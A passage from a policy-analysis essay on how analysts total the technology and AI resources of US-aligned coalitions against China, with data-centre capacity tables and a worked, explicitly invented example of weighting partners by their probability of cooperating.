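The reply therefore works only when authors state the list as a condition, as in "if these 37 states pooled their production, they would lead in four layers". Goujon and colleagues omit the condition in their summary, where they state flatly that only a coalition can match China, but acknowledge it in their closing pages, where they admit that harmonious policymaking in the G7+ "is not today's reality".

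A lead over China would be better evidence for a strategy if it depended on fewer states. The United States, the EU and Japan together have about 37% of world manufacturing, enough to lead China without India, Mexico or Taiwan. A government can use that finding to identify which relationships it must keep. A lead that appears only when a thirtieth member is counted is much weaker support, because any of several governments could undo it.

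### Having inputs, sharing them and being persuaded to share

A list of partners can imply three separate claims: that the partners have the inputs, that they would share them, and that American policy could make them do so. The totals are evidence only for the first. Doshi acknowledged the gap when he told ChinaTalk that the central task is to turn a "theoretical advantage into reality".

Recent evidence on sharing is mixed. The Netherlands, Japan and South Korea have joined the United States in restricting exports to China, according to JPMorganChase. But partners are divided over mobile spectrum. China reserved the upper part of the 6 GHz band for mobile broadband, and Goujon and colleagues report that India, Brazil and countries across the EU signalled in 2025 that they would do the same. The United States gave the whole band to Wi-Fi, and among major markets only Canada, South Korea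 and Saudi Arabia made the same choice. Grouping states by spectrum policy would therefore put much of the EU with China and Saudi Arabia with the United States.

Many governments also want AI systems that no foreign power can switch off. Goujon and colleagues write that middle powers became more worried about depending on American technology when Anthropic suspended its Fable 5 model for all users a few days after launch. Brookings (2026) finds that almost no country can feasibly build every layer of the AI stack at home, and that trying can fragment markets and waste public money. It recommends "managed interdependence", in which countries identify where they depend on others and then spread the risk among several partners.

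American policy has influenced some states' choices. IANS's *India seen as pivotal in US strategy to counter China* reports that Under Secretary of State Jacob Helberg told Congress India had joined Pax Silica in February 2026. Huawei's attempts to sell AI chips in the UAE, Saudi Arabia, Thailand and Malaysia largely failed under American pressure. These cases show that Washington can get a government to sign an agreement or can block a sale. But adding a state's compute, researchers and money to a bloc's total implies that its government would hand them over, and none of these cases required a government to do so.

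Policy can also push partners away. Doshi notes that President Trump raised tariffs on allies, threatened to seize territory from a NATO member and at one point taxed Indian goods more heavily than Chinese ones. Clark Packard of the Cato Institute, a Washington think-tank, told Congress that broad tariffs could undermine a coalition against Beijing, according to IANS's *China's economic grip alarms US Congress*. Doshi thinks the damage can be repaired, because alliances survived the Vietnam War and the invasion of Iraq. He proposes a bargain in which allies invest in American industry and get access to American technology and customers. The plan is plausible, but by proposing it Doshi acknowledges that the coalition does not yet exist in the form the totals suggest.

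### How to report a comparison fairly

The usual guide for building an index is the *Handbook on Constructing Composite Indicators* (2008), by the OECD and the European Commission's Joint Research Centre. It warns that people can misuse an index to support a policy they already want if they do not explain how they built it. It recommends recalculating the results with different indicators, weights and methods to see which findings still hold. The handbook is mainly about what to measure, but the same test works for the choice of which states to count.

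An analyst should write down the membership rule and the date it applies before looking at any totals. The rule should be specific, such as "states with a US defence treaty on 1 January 2026", because a vague label like "like-minded partners" would let the analyst add India after seeing that the bloc is short of engineers.

The next step is to publish the figures state by state, so that readers who disagree with the rule can apply their own. JPMorganChase's data centre figures are partly broken down this way. They list India and the United Kingdom separately, but combine Japan with South Korea and put the whole Middle East in one group, so nobody can count Israel and the UAE without also counting Iran. Taiwan has no entry of its own. Rhodium's index gives one score for the United States and one combined score for its 36 partners.

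The analyst can then show a narrow, a middle and a wide list. Here is one way to do that with JPMorganChase's figures, within the limits of its groups:

| List | Members | Capacity | Ratio to China |
|---|---|---|---|
| No partners | United States | 53.7 GW | 1.7 |
| Narrow | Adds Japan, South Korea, the United Kingdom, Australia and New Zealand | 64.5 GW | 2.0 |
| Middle | Adds the EU | 76.4 GW | 2.4 |
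| Wide | Adds India and the Middle East | 81.1 GW | 2.5 |

Removing the EU alone from the wide list leaves 69.2 GW of data-centre capacity, and removing India alone leaves 77.5 GW, both more than twice China's capacity. Removing the United States alone leaves 27.4 GW, which is less than China has. The lead in data centres therefore depends on the United States, and an analyst can report it without settling which other states to count.

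These gigawatts include every kind of data centre, and JPMorganChase cites estimates that as many as 80% of China's may be idle. Adding up also assumes that more of one thing makes up for less of another. The handbook calls this compensability and discusses methods that limit it. For chips, the simplest safeguard is to list, next to the total, the production steps that only one member can perform, because additional data centres in India cannot replace Dutch lithography machines.

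### Weighting doubtful members by probability

An analyst can multiply a doubtful state's inputs by the probability that it would cooperate, instead of counting them fully or not at all. None of the four arguments uses this method, so the numbers below are invented.

Suppose the United States has 40 units of some input and China has 70. Japan, South Korea and Taiwan have 20 each, and each has a 90% chance of cooperating with the United States. The expected total for the American side is 40 + 3 × (0.9 × 20) = 94, which looks like a comfortable lead of 24 over China.

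However, the American side will have 100, 80, 60 or 40 units, depending on how many partners cooperate, and never 94. It needs at least two partners to stay ahead of China, and the chance that at least two will cooperate depends on whether their decisions are linked.

| Partners that cooperate | American side | Chance if decisions are independent | Chance if one crisis removes all three |
|---|---|---|---|
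| 3 | 100 | 72.9% | 90% |
| 2 | 80 | 24.3% | 0% |
| 1 | 60 | 2.7% | 0% |
| 0 | 40 | 0.1% | 10% |

The American side has a 2.8% chance of falling behind if its three partners decide independently, and a 10% chance if a single crisis would remove all three. In both cases, each partner has a 90% chance of cooperating and the expected total is 94. An analyst who gave only the partners' separate probabilities would understate the risk in the second case by more than two-thirds.

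Real crises would probably fall between these extremes. If the crisis had a 10% chance of happening and left each partner with a 50% chance of cooperating, the risk of falling behind would be about 6%, provided each partner's overall probability of cooperating stayed at 90%. To calculate this, the analyst has to estimate how likely the crisis is and how likely each state is to cooperate with and without it.

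A blockade of Taiwan could hurt several partners at once by cutting off Taiwanese exports and the shipping on which Japan and South Korea depend. New American tariffs could weaken cooperation with the EU, Japan, South Korea and India in the same month. Chinese economic pressure speeds up the partners' cooperation in Rhodium's "Winning" scenario, but wins concessions from Washington and other governments in "Game Over". A list that includes all of these partners may look diversified because it has dozens of members and no single one is essential, but still depend on how one government, in Washington or Beijing, behaves.
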